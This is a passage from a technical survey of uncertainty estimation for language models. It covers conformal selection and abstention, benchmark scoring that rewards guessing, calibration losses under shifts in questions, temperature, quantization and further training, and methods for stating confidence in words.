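It then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value in a batch of m answers is at most αk/m, and selects the k answers with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are 999 calibration answers and 200 new ones, and α = 0.1. For 100 answers to be selected, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05, so at most 49 wrong calibration answers may score at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the 100. At that rate, about ten of the 200 new answers would be both wrong and selected, which is 10% of the 100 selected.

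Under the guarantee, a batch with no selected answers counts as having no errors. If the method selects nothing from half of the batches, the error rate in the other half could be 20% and the average would still meet a 10% limit. For a batch of one, the rule and its guarantee are the same as in conformal abstention. Conformal selection therefore suits a hospital that screens a day's draft reports together better than a chatbot that must answer each question immediately.

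*Conformal Alignment* found that simple models, such as logistic regression on common uncertainty measures, were often good enough to score the answers. *ACS* (2025) adds an interactive version that can update its scoring model as it screens answers. Both versions kept the false discovery rate below the target on TriviaQA and CoQA, with correctness measured by ROUGE-L. The interactive version's advantage was largest when there were few labelled examples or the target was strict.

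### Choosing the answer rate first

Xu and colleagues let the user choose how often the system answers, and then calculate how reliable the answers are. They set the threshold at a quantile of the uncertainty scores from n calibration questions. For a target answer rate q, the system answers a new question with probability between q and q + 1/(n+1). This participation guarantee needs no correctness labels.

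The second guarantee is a lower bound on the share of given answers that are right:

(1 − β) / (q + 1/(n+1)) · c/n.

Here c is the number of right answers among the n calibration answers, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those right answers that pass the threshold. Suppose the model is right on 600 of 999 questions, the target answer rate is 50%, and 420 of the 600 right answers pass. The bound is then about 84%, almost the same as the system's accuracy on the calibration questions it answers (420 out of 500).

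This bound is better read as an estimate of accuracy. Its proof treats c/n, which is only estimated from the calibration set, as the true probability of a right answer. The bound also has almost no margin for sampling error, so it will be slightly too high for nearly half of all calibration sets.

The uncertainty score uses the language model's internal activations. It measures how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's representation of the text, how far they rotate it, and whether the result resembles the representations from earlier correct answers. A small model trained on labelled answers combines these signals with token probabilities.

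For Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, this score had a higher AUROC than eight other measures on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.62 for semantic entropy. Most of the other measures used no labelled training data. On average, 75% of the answers the system gave were correct.

### Why models guess

An abstention threshold can be added to any model, but a model can also say "I don't know" without one. Current models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

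"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that evaluations encourage models to guess rather than abstain. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who optimize for such scores will tend to produce models that guess.

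Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it can expect −0.2 points and should abstain.

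Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets four of them right. Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses scores 64 and the model that abstains scores 60. With t = 0.75, the scores are −44 and 60. A model's total score is positive only if fewer than 25% of the answers it gives are wrong, so this scoring gives errors the same relative weight as a limit of α = 1 − t on the second error rate.

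Some national exams already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding explicit confidence targets to established benchmarks, because developers may ignore separate tests for hallucinations. If the target is hidden, a cautious model can score best under one penalty and a bold model under another. Stating the target lets one model do well at every target by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. They call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a probability. They acknowledge that the scoring still treats all errors as equally serious.

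### The guessing rate

A third figure, the guessing rate, measures how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, which neither of the two error rates shows.

Its denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. A model that never abstains has a guessing rate of 100%, even if it makes only one mistake. A model with a higher guessing rate can also give more reliable answers. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 50% is wrong on 10% of all questions, and 11% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that answers 40% correctly and has a guessing rate of 10% is wrong on 6% of all questions, but 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. Users therefore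 need to know a model's accuracy as well as its guessing rate to judge how far to trust its answers.

### Whether announced payoffs change behaviour

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt alone can make models abstain more selectively. Their prompt asks for a confidence score, lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announces payoffs: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%. When a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer.

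Each cell in the table gives the share of PopQA questions answered, followed by the share of those answers that were wrong. The confidence threshold applies to the model's stated confidence and is set to match I-CALM's answer rate.

| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | Confidence threshold | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% | 29%, 22% | 56%, 32% | 56%, 36% |
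| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% | 70%, 33% | 71%, 33% | 71%, 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68% | 0.2%, 12% | 45%, 57% | 45%, 52% |

I-CALM made all three models more selective. The figures in the table imply that GPT-5 mini's guessing rate fell from about 95% with the plain question to about 31%. The model withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. But a simple threshold on its stated confidence did slightly better at the same answer rate. GPT-5 mini also did not follow the payoffs exactly, since its error rate was 36% and a model that answered only when its chance of being right was above 70% would have an error rate below 30%.

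Each part of the prompt contributed. When the prompt left out the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. When it left out the request for a confidence score, the model answered only 25%, and 26% of those answers were wrong.

GPT-5 mini follows the payoff arithmetic only loosely, even when the payoffs are extreme. In what appears to be a version without the principles, 41.8% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have stopped it from answering unless it was more than 99% sure, but the error rate stayed almost the same, at 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%. With that reward, a model that maximized its payoff would never answer, because a right answer still earned only one point, but GPT-5 mini gave 68% of the right answers it could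 have given.

This is a problem for using Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme as a prompt, because the scheme relies on the penalty and gives no points for abstaining. It does not test their main proposal, changing the scores that developers optimize for. A model trained under such penalties might learn to respond to them. Until then, an engineer who needs a particular error rate should set the threshold using labelled questions. Zong and colleagues describe how to do this with the confidence scores from their prompt, and their method gives a finite-sample guarantee on the error rate among the answers the model gives.

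## When the questions or the model change after calibration

A calibrated threshold is reliable only while new questions and answers resemble the calibration examples. Over time, users ask about new topics, and developers update the model or run it with different settings. The system will keep using the old threshold to produce prediction sets and filtered answers, but their true error rate may no longer match α.

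The model in the earlier example answers 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, so its accuracy is 80% when one third of the questions are hard. If the share of hard questions rises to two thirds, accuracy falls to ⅓ × 0.95 + ⅔ × 0.50 = 65%, although the model handles each kind of question as well as before. If it assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, it is now overconfident by 15 percentage points, but it is still calibrated if it assigns 0.95 on easy questions and 0.50 on hard ones. Prediction sets that cover 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones also drop from 80% to 65% coverage. Separate thresholds that give 80% coverage in each group would keep overall coverage at 80% with any mix.

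The conformal proof requires the new question's score to be equally likely to take any position among the calibration scores, and this no longer holds after the questions or the model change. Coverage is then the share of new scores at or below the old threshold. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, therefore measure the loss of coverage by comparing the old and new score distributions at that threshold. A large change in the questions can be harmless if the share of scores at or below the threshold stays the same, and some changes raise coverage and make the sets larger than necessary.

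### Changes in the questions

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how well thresholds calibrated on one subject work on another. They used multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects and tested all 272 ordered pairs of subjects on each of 16 open models, with a coverage target of 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short.

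Coverage can also fall when users ask about the same subjects in different proportions, because a threshold shared across subjects can be too lenient for some of them. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* found this for texts about landmarks. If users began to ask mostly about landmarks, average coverage would presumably fall below the target, although the paper did not test this.

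In these examples, the mix of questions changes but the correct answer to each question stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Correct answers can also change. After a country elects a new leader, a model trained before the election will still name the previous leader with the same confidence.

### Changes in the model's settings

Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization), and many services let users change the temperature. Both change the probabilities that conformal scores are based on, without any further training.

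For instance, the classifier in the first conformal example gave the picture 0.55 for "fox", 0.31 for "squirrel", 0.09 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", and the prediction set included every label with at least 0.28. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.74, 0.23, 0.02 and 0.01. "Fox" is still the top label, so accuracy is unchanged, but "squirrel" drops out of the set, which now misses the correct label if the animal is a squirrel.

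In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks with fixed answer options. They combined three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures between 0.5 and 2, for 12 settings. The table shows average coverage for the eight models running at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, with a target of 90%. The last two columns show the average and the worst result when calibration used one of the other 11 settings.

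| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 64% | 51% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90% | 86% | 83% |

On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect also varied between models. Averaged over all four temperatures in use, the lowest coverage on DBpedia-14 was 22% for one model and 89% for another.

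Low temperatures caused the largest losses in coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that quantization alone can also reduce coverage, but their main comparisons do not isolate its effect. For each setting in use, nine of the 11 other calibration settings had a different temperature.

If the settings are known, an engineer can calibrate with them. If they are unknown, the engineer can calibrate separately for each possible setting and use the largest threshold. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α under each of those settings, but not under others, and it makes the sets larger. It restored coverage to the target in nearly all of the tests. A single threshold calibrated on a mixture of all the settings did not, because it guarantees coverage only on average over that mixture. Its coverage on MMLU-Pro was 69%.

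The audit did not include free text, but temperature affects answer frequencies there in the same way. If a model has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. If the model's semantic confidence was calibrated at temperature 1, it will be nine points too high on such questions at 0.5.

### Further training

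Shihab and colleagues trained five models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of tasks. After each task, they tested the updated model on earlier tasks using the old conformal thresholds. Across seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by about 21 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell by five to six. In the most extreme case, coverage for Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

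Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability, while coverage depends on the probability of the correct label even when it ranks second or third. Training can therefore change coverage without changing many top answers. After training on film reviews, one small model's coverage on MNLI, a test of entailment between sentences, fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. This contrast is partly due to the model's weak starting accuracy, which at 30% was slightly worse than guessing among the three labels and had little room to fall.

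Recalibrating after every update restores most of the lost coverage. On the sequence with the largest losses, Llama-3 8B lost 33 points of coverage with the old thresholds. Shihab and colleagues kept 200 labelled examples per task out of training and used them to set a new threshold for each task, which reduced the loss to 1.8 points. The loss was 5.6 points with one shared threshold for all tasks and 12.8 points with a threshold based only on the latest task.

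For free text, recalibration also requires generating new answers and checking them. Checking takes little work if software can compare the answers with existing reference answers. If people have to label the claims, as in the original version of conformal factuality, they must label claims again after each update because the new model makes different ones.

### Changes in the claims a model makes

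Chen and colleagues tested whether a conformal filter for false claims still works when the calibration claims come from another model. They filtered Qwen3-4B's answers with thresholds from two calibration sets of 50 questions each. One set contained Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled claims from GPT-4, and the other contained Qwen3-4B's own claims.

With the GPT-4 claims, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some entailment-based scores still met the target, but they kept far fewer true claims and were not reliably robust when the researchers switched to other models. The comparison changed the labelling as well as the model, because people had labelled the GPT-4 claims and gpt-5-nano labelled the others.

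In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. They kept a false claim only if the model judged that it could have made the claim itself. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the rate of false claims rose, because a filter has to catch every false claim in an answer to make it fully correct. For example, if a filter catches each false claim 80% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with one false claim has an 80% chance of ending up correct, and an answer with five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

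The researchers then added false claims to the calibration answers too. When the test answers had 25% false claims, calibrating on answers with 10% still left factuality far below the target, while calibrating on answers with 25% brought it back to the target. But the threshold became so strict that many more answers were left empty. An engineer would also need to know the rate of false claims in advance.

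### Weighting calibration examples by likelihood ratios

If only the mix of questions changes, old calibration examples are still useful as long as those that resemble the new questions count for more. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. Each calibration question x gets the weight

r(x) = (probability of x among new questions) / (probability of x among calibration questions).

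The threshold is the smallest q for which

Σ_{i: s_i ≤ q} r(x_i) / (Σ_j r(x_j) + r(x_new)) ≥ 1 − α,

where s_i is the score of the correct answer to calibration question i. The term r(x_new) accounts for the unknown score of the new question, which the method treats as infinite.

Suppose there are 200 easy and 100 hard calibration questions, and after calibration the share of hard questions rises from one third to two thirds. Each easy question then has a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, and each hard one has a weight of 2. The new threshold restores 80% coverage on average, for instance with 98% on easy questions and 71% on hard ones. The guarantee is still marginal, so coverage on hard questions can remain below 80%.

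Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of examples, which is

(Σ r(x_i))² / Σ r(x_i)² = 300² / (200 × 0.25 + 100 × 4) = 200.

The 300 examples therefore give a threshold about as stable as one from 200 equally weighted examples.

This method needs three things:

- **The same correct answers and scores.** The chance that a given answer is correct must stay the same for each question, and so must the score. Weighting questions does not help if the model itself has changed.
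- **Overlap.** Calibration data must include every kind of question that users will ask. If a new question has a weight of 50 and the calibration weights add up to 300, the unknown score has 50/350, or 14%, of the total weight. At α = 0.1, no finite threshold is then high enough, so the set must include every possible answer.
- **Known ratios.** Engineers usually estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration questions from new ones. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both and gives a question an 80% chance of being new, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

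Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate these ratios directly from text, because prompts can differ in too many ways. Their method instead trains the classifier on embeddings of the prompts. It also replaces r(x_new) with the largest weight of any calibration question, so one unusual prompt can no longer force the system to return every answer. In the example above, this reduces the weight of the unknown score from 14% to 2/302, or about 0.7%.

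This change makes the sets more useful but gives up the exact guarantee. The new lower bound on coverage is 1 − α minus a penalty, which is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar scores. The method needs a batch of unlabeled new questions to train the classifier, so it can't handle the first question from an unfamiliar source.

In the tests on pairs of subjects, this method raised median coverage for all 16 models but made the sets modestly larger. It helped most where standard conformal prediction had missed the target by the most, but coverage for some pairs stayed below 90%. Lin and colleagues note that free text would require different scores and a different evaluation method.

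### Bounding the loss of coverage

Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 how much coverage a conformal method can lose when the data are not exchangeable. An engineer chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example, without looking at the data. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ_i w_i · d_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the data before and after swapping calibration example i with the new question. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for exchangeable data.

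In the example with easy and hard questions, the distance is one third for every calibration example. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 33 percentage points, but the actual loss was 15.

Giving old data less weight can reduce the bound on lost coverage. Suppose 1,000 calibration examples from last year have a distance of 0.3, and 200 recent ones have a distance of 0.05. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 26 points. Giving the old examples a weight of 0.1 reduces the maximum loss to 13 points. Dropping them reduces it to 5 points, but the effective sample size falls from 429 to 200, so the threshold varies more by chance.

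*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) applies this approach to text generation. At each step, the method finds the 100 stored states from calibration texts that are nearest to the model's internal state. The closest ones get the largest weights, and a threshold computed with these weights determines which tokens the model may choose next.

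They tested the method on two tasks with a target of 90%. For translation into English, coverage ranged from 83% to 91%, depending on the language, the model and the distance measure. For general text, it ranged from 94% to 97%, although the calibration texts came from Wikipedia and the test texts from other websites. They then simulated a larger change by adding random noise to the models' internal states. Coverage stayed close to the target because the sets grew.

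These results are weak evidence of whether a whole answer is correct, because errors accumulate from token to token. The sets were also large, averaging at least 15% of the vocabulary, which is 7,500 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000.

Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that the distances in the bound are hard to estimate, so an engineer can't calculate the possible loss of coverage in advance. Their weights also depend on the data, which the original proof does not allow. Without a usable bound, the evidence for the method is the coverage it reached in these tests.

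### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

If a system learns whether each answer was right, it can correct its threshold as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, replaces the fixed α with a working value α_t. After question t, the update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

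Adding up the updates over T questions gives

average error = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The working value cannot fall far below 0. Once it is below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so the set can't miss and the working value rises again. Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the average error over 1,000 questions is therefore at most about 1.1 points above 10%. This holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an adversary.

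However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. After 400 successes in a row, the working value is 0.5. If the questions then become much harder, it may take 45 misses to bring the value back to about 0.1, and the guarantee does little to protect users who arrive during those misses.

The method also needs feedback on every answer, which most chatbots do not get. In free text, no set can contain every possible answer, so the average error cannot fall below the minimum achievable risk, whatever the working value. Abstention can serve as the safe option instead if it does not count as an error. Bounding the average error then limits the share of all questions answered wrongly, not the share of given answers that are wrong.

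Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested this approach on abstention thresholds carried over from one dataset to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, with a fixed threshold and with all seven step sizes for the online version. But the update rule printed in the paper moves the threshold the wrong way. When errors are too frequent, it lowers the score required to answer, so the system answers more questions. If the experiments used this rule, they are not evidence against online adjustment.

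### Abstaining when the questions change

An abstention rule can, in principle, respond to harder questions by answering fewer of them. Kotte gives a minimum for how many it must decline. If the model would get a share μ of all questions wrong and at most a share α of the given answers may be wrong, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. This minimum assumes a perfect score that withholds only wrong answers. In the example with easy and hard questions, the error rate rises from 20% to 35%. For α = 0.1, the minimum abstention rate therefore rises from 11% to 28%, and any real score will require more. Averaged over five models, the error rate on Natural Questions was 80% in Kotte's tests, so at least 78% abstention would have been necessary.

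*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to certify abstention under distribution shift. The system picks from a fixed list of options, for example to identify what a customer wants, and abstains if its estimated risk of error exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold separately for each known source of questions, using Learn Then Test. The error rate among the answers it gives is then at most α for at least 90% of calibration sets, but this guarantee holds only if new questions from that source are exchangeable with its calibration examples.

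The certificate covers only shifts between known sources. For unfamiliar questions, the system uses the stricter of two existing thresholds as a precaution, but Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

They tested the system on nine changed sets of questions, with three training runs for each of two models. At α = 0.1, the error rate exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests for Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 33% of the questions on average, and in 6 of 27 for Qwen3-4B, which answered 60%. With a threshold on the model's highest option probability instead, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 tests for Qwen3-0.6B and 5 for Qwen3-4B. At α = 0.05, the full system's error rate never exceeded the target, but only because the system abstained on nearly every question.

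When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, the system still answered about 60% of the questions. Asking a language model a question with a false premise creates a similar problem.

With labelled examples from a new source, the system can certify another threshold, but small samples limit how well this works. With 160 examples per source, Qwen3-0.6B answered 45% of one set of customer requests with an error rate of 4.5%. On financial news topics, it answered only about five of 400 questions and got 40% of those wrong.

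### Failures that can be detected without labels

Saeed and colleagues also tested whether a system can notice a change without knowing the correct answers. Each test stream had 200 ordinary questions followed by 200 changed ones. The table shows how often three detectors raised an alarm, with Qwen3-0.6B's result first and Qwen3-4B's second. The first two detectors add up small deviations and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit.

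| Detector | New subject area | New kinds of request | Different mix of correct labels | Altered answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from known questions | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |
| Highest option probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% |
| Mix of predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% |

New subjects were easy to detect, often within about a dozen questions. Detectors based on single questions or on confidence missed a change in the mix of correct labels, because each question still looked normal. Counting the predicted labels revealed the change after about 36 questions. Free text has no fixed labels to count, so a similar detector would have to track something like the topics of the answers.

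An alarm does not show whether coverage has fallen. In these tests, the changed mix of labels set off the detector but did not reduce accuracy. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after each alarm, but when the new questions came from MMLU, the error rate for Qwen3-4B still exceeded 10% in 84% of the streams.

Changes to the model are easier to detect, because an engineer can rerun the old calibration questions and compare the outputs. The engineer can then use the same questions to set a new threshold. Rerunning them regularly can also reveal changes that a provider hasn't announced.

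A method that uses only the questions and the model's outputs cannot detect a failure that changes neither. If a model keeps naming a leader who left office after an election, the correct answer has changed but the question, the model's answer and its confidence have not, so the method must give the same result as before the election.

Finding such errors requires checking a random sample of recent answers. Suppose the permitted error rate is 10%, and an engineer checks 100 answers and raises an alarm if 16 or more are wrong. If the true rate is still 10%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If the rate has risen to 20%, the check detects the increase about 87% of the time. Detecting smaller increases requires larger samples, and a rare topic needs its own sample because its errors hardly affect the overall rate.

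## Telling the user how certain an answer is

A system with a calibrated threshold or a measured error rate still has to convey that information to the user. It can give a percentage ("I'm about 80% sure"), a hedge ("probably"), a set of candidate answers or a deliberately vague answer.

### Calibrated, faithful and informative statements

A statement such as "I'm about 80% sure" is calibrated if 80% of the answers that come with it are right. It is faithful if about 80% of further samples from the model agree with the answer given. A model's statements are informative if they differ between questions it tends to get right and those it tends to get wrong.

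A model can have any one of these properties without the other two. Like the model in the earlier example, each of the three invented models in the table correctly answers 95% of easy questions, 50% of hard ones and 80% overall.

| Model | Samples that agree (easy, hard) | Stated confidence (easy, hard) | Only property |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 60% | 80%, 80% | Calibrated |
| B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | Faithful |
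| C | 100%, 60% | 70%, 20% | Informative |

Model A gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Model B gives the same answer however often someone asks a question, and accurately reports that consistency, but one in five of its answers is wrong. Model C's stated confidence is too low on both kinds of question, but a user can still tell which answers to check first.

### What a marginal guarantee allows a system to say

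Suppose a conformal method returns 1,000 prediction sets with 80% coverage. Of these, 600 contain a single answer, which is correct in 540 cases (90%). The other 400 contain several answers, and 260 of them include a correct one (65%). The guarantee holds across all 1,000 sets, but "80% sure" is too low for the single-answer sets and too high for the others, and the user can see which kind they received.

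To tell a user that an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, an engineer has to check how often answers given that figure are correct. Cherian and colleagues' adjustable guarantee meets this requirement because it is conditional on the probability the system reports. The table lists some statements and the evidence each one needs.

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "On questions like yours, 80% of this system's answers contain no errors." | A marginal guarantee from questions of the same kind |
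| "I'm about 80% sure of this answer." | Labelled examples in which about 80% of the answers given this figure were right |
| "I gave this answer in eight out of ten attempts." | Ten samples, without any labels |
| "There is an 80% chance that one of these three answers is right." | Labelled examples of sets with three answers |

### Asking a model for a number

The simplest way to get a confidence percentage is to ask the model for one, which researchers call verbalized confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested this approach with 15 frontier models and 200 questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

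The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, but this does not prove that they were badly calibrated. On questions with four options, guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21, although it is perfectly calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score is best when a forecaster can justify confidences near 0 or 1, so it should be read together with accuracy.

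### Training with a scoring rule

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use it to train models that reason before they answer. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and earns

R = a − (q − a)².

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second penalizes misplaced confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

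p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected score is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When p = 0.6, stating 0.6 confidence gives an expected score of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20.

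The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would make deliberate errors worthwhile again, even with the correctness term, because it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error stated with 0% confidence would earn 0. The reward with the Brier penalty does not train the model to abstain, since even an answer that is unlikely to be correct earns slightly more than zero on average if the model states its confidence accurately.

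Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
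|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the second row, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, which suggests that the model's stated confidence was near 100% almost every time. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. With the Brier term, the AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, so the stated confidence became somewhat informative as well as better calibrated.

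Calibration transferred only partly to new subjects, where the error was still large at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A version first trained on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty reached 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

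### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

A long text makes many claims, so readers can learn little about any one of them from a single percentage for the whole text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge such a text by the forecasts that people make after reading it. For example, a doctor reads a generated case report and then estimates how likely each diagnosis is. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if the doctor's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that when the doctor gives the leading diagnosis a 60% chance, it is correct 60% of the time. The same text may not be calibrated for another reader who interprets "fairly sure" differently.

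The training has two steps:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A second language model merges them into one paragraph and states a confidence for each claim, based on how many of the originals contain it. The first model then learns to write such paragraphs directly.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to answer a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer.

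Suppose the evidence supports a 60% probability for diagnosis A and 40% for diagnosis B. A text that leads the reader to these probabilities receives an average reward of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.67, while one that leads the reader to 95% and 5% receives −1.23. The logarithm works here because the reward depends on the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer, so the model gains nothing by naming a wrong one. Small language models replace human readers, who would be too slow for this training.

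Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA and compared it with a version trained on the same data for accuracy alone. With the new method, both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts, and accuracy was equal or higher. With simulated readers, this also held for Jeopardy questions, science exams and biomedical questions. Readers were about as well calibrated as they were with GPT-4's texts, although GPT-4 made far fewer errors.

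The method also worked for biographies of 500 people, a task not included in training. Individual claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of models that stated no confidence. Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew. Real users combine a text with their own knowledge, so their forecasts may be better or worse calibrated.

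### Matching hedges to the model's own samples

Both kinds of training above need questions with known answers. Faithfulness does not, because it compares a model's words only with its other answers. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define the faithfulness of a response with n assertions as

1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

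Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to an assertion from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the assertion. Faithfulness is one minus the absolute difference between the two. Suppose a model writes that the Titanic "probably" sank on 15 April 1912, and a reader takes "probably" to mean 70%. If eight of the 20 samples name another date, confidence is 60% and faithfulness is 0.9.

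To compare models, the researchers average this score across all confidence levels, weighting each level equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on PopQA and Natural Questions, because none of them hedged. Prompts that asked for hedges raised the best result to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence.

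Even 0.70 is a poor result, because a model that described every answer as fifty-fifty would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, although those descriptions would carry no information. A good score therefore needs a second check, such as a plot of decisiveness against confidence.

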